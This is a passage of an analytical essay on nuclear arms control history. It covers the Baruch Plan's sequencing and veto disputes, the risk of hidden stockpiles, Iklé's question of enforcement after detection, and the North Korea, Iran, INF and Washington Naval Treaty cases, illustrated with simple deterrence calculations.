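The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, in a section that Atomic Archive reproduces, distinguished between timing that the plan required and timing that states could negotiate. Control of raw materials had to come first because the Authority could do little until it knew where the world's uranium was and controlled it. States could negotiate when to hand over or close the American ore supplies, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the bombs, the stocks of bomb material and the laboratory at Los Alamos.

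This made technical sense, but it favored the United States. The survey that had to come first would expose one of the Soviet Union's main secrets, while almost everything the United States had to give up was left to later bargaining. The United States would have had to open its own mines too, but it got much of its uranium from the Belgian Congo and had less to hide about its deposits.

Baruch kept this order. Zaidi and Dafoe call the result a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have withdrawn after the survey having given up very little. Gromyko proposed the reverse order, destroying the bombs within three months and agreeing on controls later. *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, asked why the United States was still making bombs if it wanted to abolish them.

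The American secretary of commerce, Henry Wallace, made a similar criticism in a letter to Truman on 23 July 1946. In a passage that Zaidi and Dafoe quote, he wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States had bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases covering half the globe. Yet it was asking the Soviet Union to show both cards immediately, after which Americans would decide "whether we want to continue to play the game".

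Wallace did not assume that Soviet leaders were sincere. According to the press report *Wallace Again* (1946), he wanted the United States to seek an agreement even though the Soviet Union might prefer to stall until it had caught up. The letter became public that September, and Truman demanded his resignation on 20 September. On 2 October, Baruch told reporters that Wallace's account of the plan was "misinformation or complete distortion", according to the editors' notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*. Wallace replied that Baruch's inflexibility had caused the deadlock.

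Baruch could fairly have said that the United States would also give something away early. The negotiators needed theoretical information to understand the plan, and the consultants thought sharing it might shorten another country's bomb programme by a year or so, or perhaps not at all. The concession was small, because a committee of scientists from the bomb project had already sorted the project's secrets into three groups, and everything the negotiators needed came from the two that the committee wanted to publish, immediately or eventually, even without an agreement.

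Wallace was also right that the American plan had no timetable for giving up the bombs. Wu finds that the United States never set one during the talks. Truman had told Baruch in July that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until nobody else could arm. In October Baruch asked why America alone should make sacrifices for the sake of goodwill.

The majority in the UNAEC tried to resolve the disagreement with a general formula. The treaty would contain a schedule, and the Commission would decide when each stage was complete and the next could begin. The Commission had approved the main American proposals by ten votes to none, so the Soviet government had little reason to consider it neutral.

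In October 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that the ban and the controls take effect simultaneously. This was a real change, but governments can bring a ban into force on the day they ratify it, while an inspectorate needs years to recruit staff, survey mines and take over plants. The majority still wanted working controls before the United States gave up its bombs.

### What each side could take back

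The order of steps matters most when states cannot reverse them. If the Soviet Union had given American officials a list of its mines and laboratories, it could not have taken that information back. But a state that gives up its bombs only in the last stage can stop before then and still have them.

Suppose a state has to make the first concession. It will lose s if the agreement later collapses and gain g if everyone completes it. If p is the chance of completion, going first is worthwhile only if pg is at least (1 − p)s, which means that

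p ≥ s / (g + s).

If s is 30 and g is 20, both invented values, the state needs to believe that the agreement has at least a 60% chance of success. If the United States stood to lose 60 by destroying its bombs first and gain the same 20 from a completed agreement, it would need to believe the chance was at least 75%. Both governments could therefore prefer the final agreement to an arms race and still refuse to go first. In 1946, neither was likely to think the chance of success was nearly that high.

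Smaller steps reduce the risk. If the first state can split its concession into ten parts, each carrying a loss of 3, and the other side matches every part before the next one, the first state needs only about a 13% chance of success to take each step. The main concessions of 1946 were hard to split. A survey could proceed region by region, but it would reveal a large share of the secret as soon as it reached the main sites, and a tenth of the American stockpile was less than one bomb.

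A halt in American production would have been easier to match with the survey. The United States would have given up only future bombs, and inspectors could have checked the halt at a few enormous plants. But Baruch would not stop production until the controls were working. An earlier halt would have answered *Pravda*'s question, although nothing suggests it would have persuaded Stalin to stop his own programme.

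The existing bombs mattered less than both sides implied, because the United States could have rebuilt them. It built seven in 1946, and by 1948 it was building more than nine every three months. Gromyko's convention would also have banned production, but in its original form it provided for no inspectors to check compliance. If the United States had destroyed its bombs and kept its plants, the Soviet Union would have been only slightly safer.

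In the second year of talks, the delegates argued about this point. Wu reports that the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to call for the "destruction" of atomic weapons, while the majority's text said "disposal", which meant dismantling the bombs and using the nuclear material inside for peaceful purposes. The American delegate said the real issue was control of this material. The Soviet delegate agreed that nobody should destroy it but would not discuss control separately from destroying the weapons. In the end they could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

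### Soviet armies and American bombs

Americans also argued that equal rules on atomic weapons would leave the two countries unequal in overall military strength. Vannevar Bush had made this case inside Acheson's committee. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union still had large armies. Bush argued that the Soviet Union would be militarily superior if the United States gave up its monopoly in a single step.

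American forces shrank quickly, from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in mid-1947. But the Soviet Union also demobilised. Nikita Khrushchev said in 1960 that its forces had fallen from over 11 million to under 3 million by 1948, which still left it with about twice as many troops as the United States. It also had the advantage of being next to the countries American officials wanted to defend.

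The bomb offset the Red Army less than Bush's argument suggests. The nine bombs that existed in 1946 could have destroyed several cities but could not have stopped an army spread across eastern Europe. Wallace warned Truman that if the United States attacked Soviet cities, the Red Army would promptly occupy the rest of the continent. The American case therefore depended more on the stockpile's future growth, or on how strong Soviet leaders thought it already was, than on its actual strength at the time.

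Even so, Bush was right that a treaty covering only one kind of weapon can remove one side's main advantage while leaving the other's untouched. Negotiating about armies and bombs together would have let the delegates trade limits on one for limits on the other, but it would also have given them much more to disagree about. Baruch had wanted to cover all weapons, mainly because he thought only total disarmament could offer a guarantee. Byrnes told him that doing so would be "a serious mistake".

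### Spreading the plants

In their chapter on the Authority's organisation, also at Atomic Archive, the consultants proposed a remedy for the inequality between atomic powers. They accepted that other countries might reasonably fear the United States while Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were all on its territory. The Authority would therefore build similar plants in other countries and spread its stockpiles among them, under a plan written into its charter. Each host country could use the electricity, but host countries would be chosen on the basis of the strategic balance.

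The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend its property, because a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token" against the host country's army. If one country seized the plants on its soil, others could seize theirs, so the first would gain no immediate advantage. The Authority would also keep its stocks small and hard to use in weapons. The consultants estimated that a country would need at least a year after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect a war.

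The arrangement would have worked best if every country needed the same time to build a bomb, but balancing the plants among countries would not have made them equally prepared. Suppose that each needs twelve months and the others respond a month after the first seizure. The first country then has a monopoly for one month. But if it has secretly designed a bomb and prepared the other parts, it might need only three months after the seizure. The others would still finish in month thirteen, leaving it with a monopoly for ten months.

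According to Wu, Baruch believed that the plan gave between three months and a year of warning, although it is unclear where he got this estimate. American engineers also had experience building bombs, which the Authority could not redistribute. The consultants counted it as an important part of the American lead.

Choosing which countries would host the plants would also have been difficult. If the Authority had put one plant in each of the five permanent members of the Security Council, four of the five would have been in countries that voted for the American plan. Soviet leaders would probably have counted plants by alliance rather than by country. Extra plants on Soviet territory might have corrected the imbalance, but they would have required foreign staff, whom Stalin did not want, and would have alarmed Americans.

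The plan's largest weakness was timing. The balance would have existed only after the Authority had built the new plants, and the original American plants had taken about two years to build at wartime speed. Until then, almost all the working plants would have been in the United States. The consultants offered this as reassurance to Americans, who would be "in a favorable position" if the plan collapsed partway through, but it also gave the Soviet Union a reason not to start.

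The proposal was still better than leaving the plants where they were. Once complete, it would have removed the extreme case in which one country could resume production immediately while its rivals had to start from nothing. But that benefit would have come only at the end of the transition, and the governments were arguing about its early stages.

### Hidden weapons near zero

A few hidden warheads hardly matter when countries have large arsenals, but they would be decisive in a world without atomic bombs, which the 1946 plan was meant to create. For this reason, Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who became President Kennedy's science adviser, argued in the early 1960s that countries would need more inspection as they reduced their arsenals.

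Hidden missiles become more dangerous as the agreed limit falls, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two countries agree to keep the same number of missiles, each with one warhead, but one secretly keeps 20 more. It then fires all its missiles at the other's, spreading its shots as evenly as it can. Each shot has an 80% chance of destroying its target.

| Agreed limit for each side | Victim's missiles left if the attacker did not cheat | Victim's missiles left if the attacker hid 20 |
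|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 197 |
| 100 | 20 | 17 |
| 20 | 4 | Fewer than 1 |
| 0 | No missiles on either side | None, and the cheater has all 20 |

At a limit of 1,000 missiles, hiding 20 achieves almost nothing, because the victim can still strike back with nearly 200. At a limit of 20, cheating raises the chance of destroying every opposing missile from about 1% to 44%.

The calculation assumes that the attacker knows where the missiles are. If the victim keeps some on submarines, a small force can survive even when the other side has cheated. How low countries can safely go therefore depends on how well they can protect their weapons and how thoroughly inspectors can search. This is one argument for stopping at a small, protected force instead of going to zero, at least until verification is much better.

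Thomas Schelling added in 1962 that even complete disarmament would not end the danger, because countries would still know how to rearm. Peace would then depend partly on whether one of them could gain a decisive lead by starting first. The consultants had hoped their balanced plants would prevent such a lead. By Schelling's reasoning, a hidden stockpile would be dangerous because its owner would have finished weapons while everyone else was still rebuilding.

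### Reconstructing past production

A country can hide weapons without a secret factory by understating how much bomb material it made before inspectors arrived. The inspectors then have to work out its past production from reactor records, waste and whatever equipment remains, and even records kept honestly do not add up exactly.

The American plutonium account shows how large the uncertainty can be. In 1996 the US government reported that it had acquired about 111.4 tonnes of plutonium since the 1940s. After subtracting known uses and losses, its records showed 2.8 tonnes more than it could find in its stores. It attributed the gap mainly to measurement errors, wrong estimates of how much the reactors had made, and material stuck in equipment or lost in waste. An account published in 2012 reduced the gap to 2.4 tonnes.

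Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone stole the material, and some of it may never have existed. But 2.8 tonnes is 350 times the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. A foreign inspector who found a gap this large could not tell from the accounts alone whether it came from bad measurements or a hidden stockpile. The uncertainty about Russia is larger, because outsiders have less information. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, has estimated Russia's stock of weapon-grade plutonium at about 128 tonnes, plus or minus 8 tonnes.

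The same percentage error leaves a larger absolute gap in a larger programme. If inspectors had started in 1946, when the stockpile held only nine bombs, an error of 2.5% in the material for a dozen bombs would have been less than a third of the material for one. Early control would have been politically difficult, but inspectors would have had much less history to reconstruct.

South Africa gave inspectors an unusually good chance to check a nuclear weapons programme that had ended. It had built six bombs using highly enriched uranium and was working on a seventh. Its government dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but President F. W. de Klerk revealed them only in March 1993. The IAEA therefore did not watch the dismantling and had to check afterwards whether South Africa had declared all its uranium.

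The inspectors measured the uranium and compared it with the enrichment plant's past operations. At first the figures did not balance. The inspectors went through years of operating records, interviewed staff and re-examined the waste before concluding that South Africa's declaration was consistent with what the plant could have produced. They also examined the former weapons buildings and the records of the dismantling, and watched South Africa disable its unused nuclear test shafts. They found no sign that it had kept a bomb.

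The South African case is strong evidence that inspectors can reach a credible judgement after the fact. However, the programme was small, its plant had run for little more than a decade, and the government wanted to show that it had given up the bomb. Even there, the inspectors could not prove that every kilogram was present, and they relied on access to people and records that a reluctant government could have withheld. A country with dozens of reactors and fifty years of production would be much harder to check, even if it cooperated fully.

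### Unequal ratios and unequal cuts

States have nevertheless made agreements while holding unequal arsenals. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar large warships. Japan could have 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3.

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 large American ships, many of them still under construction. He began with a sacrifice and named the ships, whereas Baruch later promised to give up bombs at an unspecified stage. Hughes could risk this because the offer would take effect only if other navies made cuts too, and everyone could see whether the United States was still building battleships.

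Japan's negotiators wanted 70% of the American tonnage and settled for 60%. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific, which made Japan's smaller fleet more effective close to home. American codebreakers had also read instructions from Tokyo allowing its delegates to accept 60% if necessary, so both espionage and the fortification agreement helped produce the final ratio.

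The treaty halted a costly race in battleships, but the navies then competed in cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936. An unequal limit can reflect the balance of power when states agree to it, but it becomes harder to defend as the weaker side grows stronger or more ambitious.

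The INF Treaty of 1987 handled unequal stockpiles differently. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the 1991 deadline, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Both sides ended at zero, so they could present the result as equal treatment even though the Soviet Union had given up a thousand more missiles.

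The order of steps was also more balanced than in 1946. The treaty gave each side three years to eliminate its longer-range missiles. After 29 months, neither could have missiles of this kind able to carry more than 200 warheads in total, so the side with more had to come down to the same level before both went to zero. Both sides exchanged data and carried out inspections during the same period, under rules that protected some of their other secrets. Each could also remove the nuclear warheads and keep them when it destroyed the missiles, which left the material problem of 1946 unsolved but made agreement easier.

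The treaty's history includes an even closer parallel with 1946. When Ronald Reagan first proposed eliminating the longer-range missiles, in November 1981, the Soviet Union had already deployed hundreds of them and the United States had no comparable missiles in Europe. Reagan offered not to deploy any if the Soviet Union dismantled its own. Soviet leaders refused to exchange existing weapons for a promise, as American leaders had in 1946. They accepted elimination six years later, after the United States had deployed its missiles and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power.

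The American deployment probably helped by giving the two sides similar missiles to give up, but Gorbachev also wanted an agreement, so it is hard to tell how much difference the deployment made. It was a risky way to create equality, since it required another round of armament first. A hidden INF missile would have mattered little, because both countries still had thousands of other nuclear weapons.

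Neither treaty required a state to give up its only route to a weapon its rival already had. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did, but it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and had to offer the rest other reasons to join.

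## Enforcement after detection

Inspectors can catch a state breaking an agreement, but other governments have to make it stop, and they may find that expensive or dangerous. Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, raised this problem in a 1960 memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, and in a January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". Most of the debate at the time was about how to detect violations, particularly of a proposed nuclear test ban. Iklé argued that a government thinking of cheating also considers how others will respond if they catch it. If it expects to block, dodge or survive the response, even excellent inspection will not deter it.

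Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, reviews the responses Iklé considered. Iklé had little faith in world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought political and economic sanctions would restrain a cautious government more than an adventurous one, and that the injured state might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. He also doubted that sanctions would work without military measures.

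Iklé divided the military measures into two kinds. "Restorative" measures bring back the balance that would have existed without the agreement, for example by having the injured state build the weapons it had given up. They deter poorly because a violator that is caught ends up roughly where it would have been anyway, while one that escapes detection gains an advantage. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than before because the injured state arms heavily against it. That threat is believable only if the injured state is plainly willing to pay for the extra weapons and risk a faster arms race. Iklé was pessimistic that states would show such willingness during the Cold War.

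### When a penalty is enough

A short calculation shows why detection alone may not deter. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and nobody punishes it, and loses L if somebody does, with both measured against keeping the agreement. Let p be the chance that others detect the cheating, and q the chance that they punish it once they have detected it. The chance of punishment is then p × q, and the expected gain from cheating is

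(1 − pq)G − pqL.

Cheating does not pay if this is negative, which means that

pq > G / (G + L).

With invented values of 10 for G and 5 for L, the chance of punishment has to exceed two thirds to deter cheating. If other states punish only half of the violations they detect, even perfect detection gives only a 50% chance of punishment, so the state will cheat.

The table keeps G at 10 and shows how good detection has to be for different penalties.

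| Loss if punished (L) | Chance of punishment must exceed | Detection needed if q = 1 | Detection needed if q = 0.75 | Detection needed if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 5 | 67% | 67% | 89% | Impossible |
| 15 | 40% | 40% | 53% | 80% |
| 30 | 25% | 25% | 33% | 50% |

The loss L would be zero if a state faced only Iklé's restorative response, because it would risk nothing by attempting a violation. In practice, the state would lose whatever it valued in the agreement, so L is seldom exactly zero.

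Raising L can lower q, because heavier penalties are usually a greater burden on the states that impose them. Suppose inspectors detect 80% of violations. If other states would impose a penalty of 10 in 70% of detected cases, the chance of punishment is 56%, which is above the 50% needed to deter a violation. If they would impose a penalty of 30 in only 20% of detected cases, the chance is 16%, which is below the 25% needed, so the heavier penalty fails to deter.

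False accusations make deterrence harder still. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, derived a more general condition that accounts for them. Suppose an honest state has a chance f of being punished by mistake and losing L. The chance of punishing a real violator must then exceed (G + fL)/(G + L). In the first example, an f of 20% raises the threshold from 67% to 73%, because a state that keeps the agreement may still be punished. Punishing states on weak evidence reduces the benefit of complying, while waiting for certainty lets too many violators escape, so Lippitz and Strait conclude that neither extreme is likely to work.

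Governments can estimate p from the number of inspectors and the quality of their instruments. They have much less evidence for estimating q. In March 1935 the German government announced that it had an air force and would bring back conscription, both of which the Versailles Treaty had forbidden, so no inspection was needed to detect the violations. The other powers protested, but three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35% the size of the British fleet, far above the Versailles limits. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study by the American think tank NIPP, tries to answer Iklé's question using four historical cases, including Versailles.

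The value of q also varies with the violator. Kaplow points out in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* that security institutions often have no formal means of punishment, so individual states nearly always decide whom to punish. States are less likely to act when the violation threatens somebody else. Roberts observed that in the 1990s Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's.

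### Baruch's penalties and the veto

The consultants who wrote the American plan of 1946 left q unspecified. According to Wu, Conant had told them that the Security Council would handle sanctions, and they thought a violation would probably lead to war but did not discuss who would start or run it. One consultant imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" sending soldiers to seize one of the Authority's plants. In this scenario, the ruler would still need about a year to make a bomb, and the other members would go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the plant before then.

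Baruch's advisers complained that this was only a warning device. Lilienthal accepted the description and replied that absolute security was unattainable. He, Acheson and their colleagues all opposed adding penalties, apparently because they thought penalties were politically unworkable at the time. Baruch also asked the military chiefs. General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that penalties would be effective or acceptable, while General Spaatz of the air forces supported penalties. The chiefs' opinions did not influence the decision, and Truman approved Baruch's version.

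Baruch wanted fixed penalties that no state could veto, so that q would be close to one. He also told the UNAEC that "to delay may be to die," which was a sensible concern. If a state needed only months to make a bomb from seized material, a long argument in the Security Council could use up all the warning time the inspectors had provided.

However, Baruch's proposal reversed American policy of the year before. While drafting the United Nations Charter, American experts had looked for a way to let the Security Council override a permanent member on security questions. They gave up because the administration would not let anyone order American forces into a future war without its consent, and because nobody thought Congress would agree to it. Baruch was now asking the Soviet Union to accept such a rule for atomic violations. Wu attributes the change partly to fear of the new weapon and partly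 to growing mistrust, since American officials thought the Soviet Union or one of its allies was the most likely violator.

The Soviet government defended the veto as the basis of the United Nations. It could count on very few votes in the Council or the UNAEC, so Moscow saw a rule that let the majority punish a permanent member as a rule for punishing the Soviet Union. In July Gromyko told the negotiators that his government could not accept the American proposals in whole or in part. His December concession on everyday voting did not extend to punishment.

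Several Americans thought the dispute over the veto was irrelevant. Within a week of Baruch's speech, the columnist Walter Lippmann argued in the *Washington Post* that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse and nobody would wait for a vote. Acheson took the same view. Wallace wrote in his letter to Truman that once a state had violated the treaty, the others would be "free to take what action they feel is necessary", including war. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant. They add that Baruch had left himself little room to compromise by overselling the issue to the American public and political elite.

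The American delegation itself came close to admitting this. Article 51 of the Charter lets states defend themselves against an armed attack without waiting for the Council. In a memorandum of July 1946, the delegation suggested that the atomic treaty count certain preparations for an atomic attack as an armed attack. Other states could then have lawfully gone to war over a serious violation, even if the violator vetoed Council action.

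The critics were right about a violation by the Soviet Union or the United States. Abolishing the veto would hardly have changed q, because no voting rule could have made a war against either of them less dangerous. Their argument is weaker for smaller violators. A Council decision can oblige every UN member to impose sanctions, and a permanent member can veto it to protect a neighbour or ally. Baruch's rule might have helped in those cases, but in 1946 it gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to reject a plan that was mainly about the great powers.

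### The debate over preventive attack

If war was the real sanction, enforcement depended on whether any state would have fought one. The late 1940s are a partial test. The United States had no treaty to enforce, but it had the only atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was building the weapon that international control was meant to prevent.

Some Americans did want to use force. In early 1946 General Groves wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy the atomic plants of any power that was not a firm and trusted ally. Over the next few years the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. After the Soviet test of 1949, the idea spread among senior officers. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly suggested that the United States should be willing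 to start a war to secure peace. The administration disowned his speech. A few days later the air force suspended the head of its war college, Major General Orvil Anderson, for saying that he could destroy the Soviet atomic plants in a week if ordered to.

Truman rejected preventive war in a radio address that September. NSC-68, the review of American strategy written that spring, had already advised against it. The review argued that most Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that an attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender.

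The military obstacles were just as serious. The United States had only a handful of bombs in 1946 and did not know where the main Soviet atomic plants were. In May 1949, a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon reported on a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would neither bring about surrender by itself nor stop the Red Army from advancing into western Europe.

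American leaders also saw no urgent need to attack. As Zaidi and Dafoe describe, many were sure the monopoly would last for years and that the United States would win any race that followed. Groves wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet industry with American industry was like comparing an oxcart with a car. Others, such as the diplomat George Kennan, thought diplomacy, a conflict or even a Soviet collapse might slow the Soviet bomb. By the time the dust samples of September 1949 showed that the monopoly had ended, an attack could no longer prevent the first Soviet bomb.

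These reasons all pointed the same way, so it is hard to say which mattered most. They suggest that even a country with a nuclear monopoly could not be relied on to punish a violation with war. A treaty would have changed some of the conditions. American planners would have known where to aim from the survey of mines and plants, they would have had earlier warning, and a clear breach might have persuaded the public that force was justified. A military response was therefore probably more likely under the Baruch Plan than the historical record suggests.

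### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and began admitting inspectors in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors analysed samples from the plant and found signs of several operations, so North Korea might have hidden enough plutonium for a bomb. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the treaty. The IAEA's board found it in breach on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council.

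The Council urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. The following spring it unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of its past plutonium production. The United States began seeking sanctions and considered bombing the site. After former President Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang, the two governments reached the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant under inspection in exchange for promised fuel oil and two power reactors. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci believed that sanctions had been important in motivating North Korea's leaders. The rewards presumably mattered too, and one case is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

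The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the United States and its partners then stopped the fuel oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it again announced its withdrawal from the treaty, with immediate effect, claiming that it had already served nearly all of its notice period in 1993. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Council in February.

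The Council discussed the matter in April and did nothing, because China opposed any action. China hosted talks among six governments from August 2003. In September 2005 North Korea promised to give up its nuclear weapons, but the parties soon disagreed about how to carry out the deal and about American financial measures against a bank in Macau. North Korea exploded its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme five days later, more than three and a half years after the referral.

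The Council knew what North Korea was doing in 2003 because North Korea had announced it. The Council also had much more warning than the year that the consultants of 1946 had thought would be enough. The obstacle was that every serious response would have hurt the states that had to carry it out. China feared a collapse on its border. South Korea opposed an attack because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and the United States was occupied with its invasion of Iraq.

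NIPP (2021) examines whether violators and enforcers in its cases had unequal stakes, and in this case they seem clearly unequal. North Korea's leaders apparently thought their survival depended on the bomb, which makes G very large, while most other governments had more pressing concerns. Quicker sanctions therefore might not have prevented the test. The Council later imposed much heavier sanctions, and North Korea carried out five more tests between 2009 and 2017.

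### Iran

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had not declared. Inspectors then found that Iran had hidden enrichment work for about 18 years. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed sanctions in four resolutions between 2006 and 2010, with Russian and Chinese support. The United States and the European Union added much harsher restrictions on banking and oil, and Iran's oil exports fell by about half in 2012 and 2013.

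The result was the July 2015 agreement between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% uranium-235, far below the roughly 90% usual in weapons, and could keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. It removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and accepted close inspection. American officials estimated that its breakout time rose from two or three months to about a year. In exchange, the other parties lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions.

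The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal also found a way to stop a veto from blocking penalties, the problem that had occupied Baruch. If any party to the deal complained of serious non-compliance, the old United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so under this "snapback" a veto could restore sanctions but not prevent them. Russia accepted the arrangement for sanctions against Iran, whereas the Soviet Union had rejected Baruch's rule in 1946, when the penalties might have applied to itself.

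The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, objecting that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. The United States was penalizing a state that was complying, the problem Lippitz and Strait had addressed in their condition. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in announced steps. It started enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium at that level, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

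On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, for the first time in almost 20 years. Israel attacked Iran the next day, but it had been planning the attack for months, so the finding was at most part of the trigger. On 22 June American aircraft bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan. The Security Council had not authorised either country's attacks. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

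The strikes badly damaged the plants, but they also interrupted verification. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the inspectors left in early July. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback, arguing that Iran had broken the 2015 limits. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed in the Council on 19 September, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. The mechanism worked as designed, but Russia and China declared it invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions, and no procedure could force them to stop trading with Iran.

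By the autumn, inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites, including the power station at Bushehr, but not to the three sites the United States had bombed. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had been unable to verify Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% for five months, although its own practice is to check such material every month. Later that month its board demanded access and a full account of the stock, and Iran cancelled its September arrangement for resuming inspections.

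Iran shows that sanctions can help produce an agreement, provided that the state can get them lifted by complying. The American withdrawal from the 2015 agreement weakened Iran's incentive to comply. The bombing imposed a much heavier penalty on Iran for its programme than any sanction had, but it left other governments knowing less about the uranium than before. If Iran tried to build a bomb from what remained, the penalty if caught (L) might be higher than in 2015, while the probability of being caught (p) would be lower.

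### Managing compliance or enforcing it

Some scholars think this view of treaties gives punishment too much weight. In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. Governments negotiate terms that suit their interests, their officials save effort by following an established rule, and most governments feel some obligation to do what they promised.

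On this account, most violations are not calculated cheating. The treaty's text may be ambiguous, or a government may lack the money or administrative skill to comply, or need more time than the treaty allows. Punishment does not help much with any of these problems. Chayes and Chayes add that sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and often ineffective, and they recommend "managing" compliance through reporting, technical help and dispute settlement. They accept that treaties can survive some non-compliance, though how much varies by treaty.

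In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states usually sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, though they did not dispute that most states comply with most treaties. They call a treaty "deep" if it requires a large departure from what states would otherwise do. High compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence that states would keep a deep one without the threat of punishment.

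The condition for deterrence gives the same result. Suppose L is 5 and the chance of punishment is 20%. This weak enforcement is enough for a shallow treaty that a state would gain only 1 by breaking, since deterrence then requires a 17% chance of punishment. A deep treaty with a gain of 10 would require 67%. If states sign only treaties they can enforce, compliance will look excellent, and an observer might wrongly conclude that enforcement is unnecessary.

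Both sides could cite the Krasnoyarsk radar, which NIPP also studied, as evidence. In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building a large radar in Siberia, at a location that the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow. The two governments argued about it for years in the treaty's consultative commission and at higher levels, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend. But the United States also penalised the Soviet Union by refusing to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was taken down. In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle it and admitted the violation. By then Gorbachev wanted better relations, so neither persuasion nor pressure may have been enough without him.

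For a ban on dangerous technology, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument for enforcement is the stronger one. Technical help is useful to a poor state that keeps bad accounts of its uranium, but it would not have changed Soviet policy on biological weapons or North Korea's nuclear policy, because both governments understood the rules. Technical help still has a place alongside enforcement, because most discrepancies that inspectors find are innocent.

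*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral et al., 2022) pools the results of 82 studies that measured the effects of treaties. These were the better-quality studies among 224 found in a search of 24,096 records, and they gave 199 estimates for 53 treaties. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall.

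They also compared treaty procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman give financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of enforcement, and conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without it. Enforcement clauses made no difference to trade and finance treaties, according to an interview with Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. One likely reason is that countries in a trade agreement can respond to a violation with their own tariffs.

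The result for oversight and transparency fits Iklé's argument. If nobody acts on a report of cheating, q is zero, and raising p has no effect. But Chayes and Chayes also get some support, because treaties seemed to have larger effects when researchers measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think this may mean that negotiating and signing change governments' behaviour more than the later legal obligations do.

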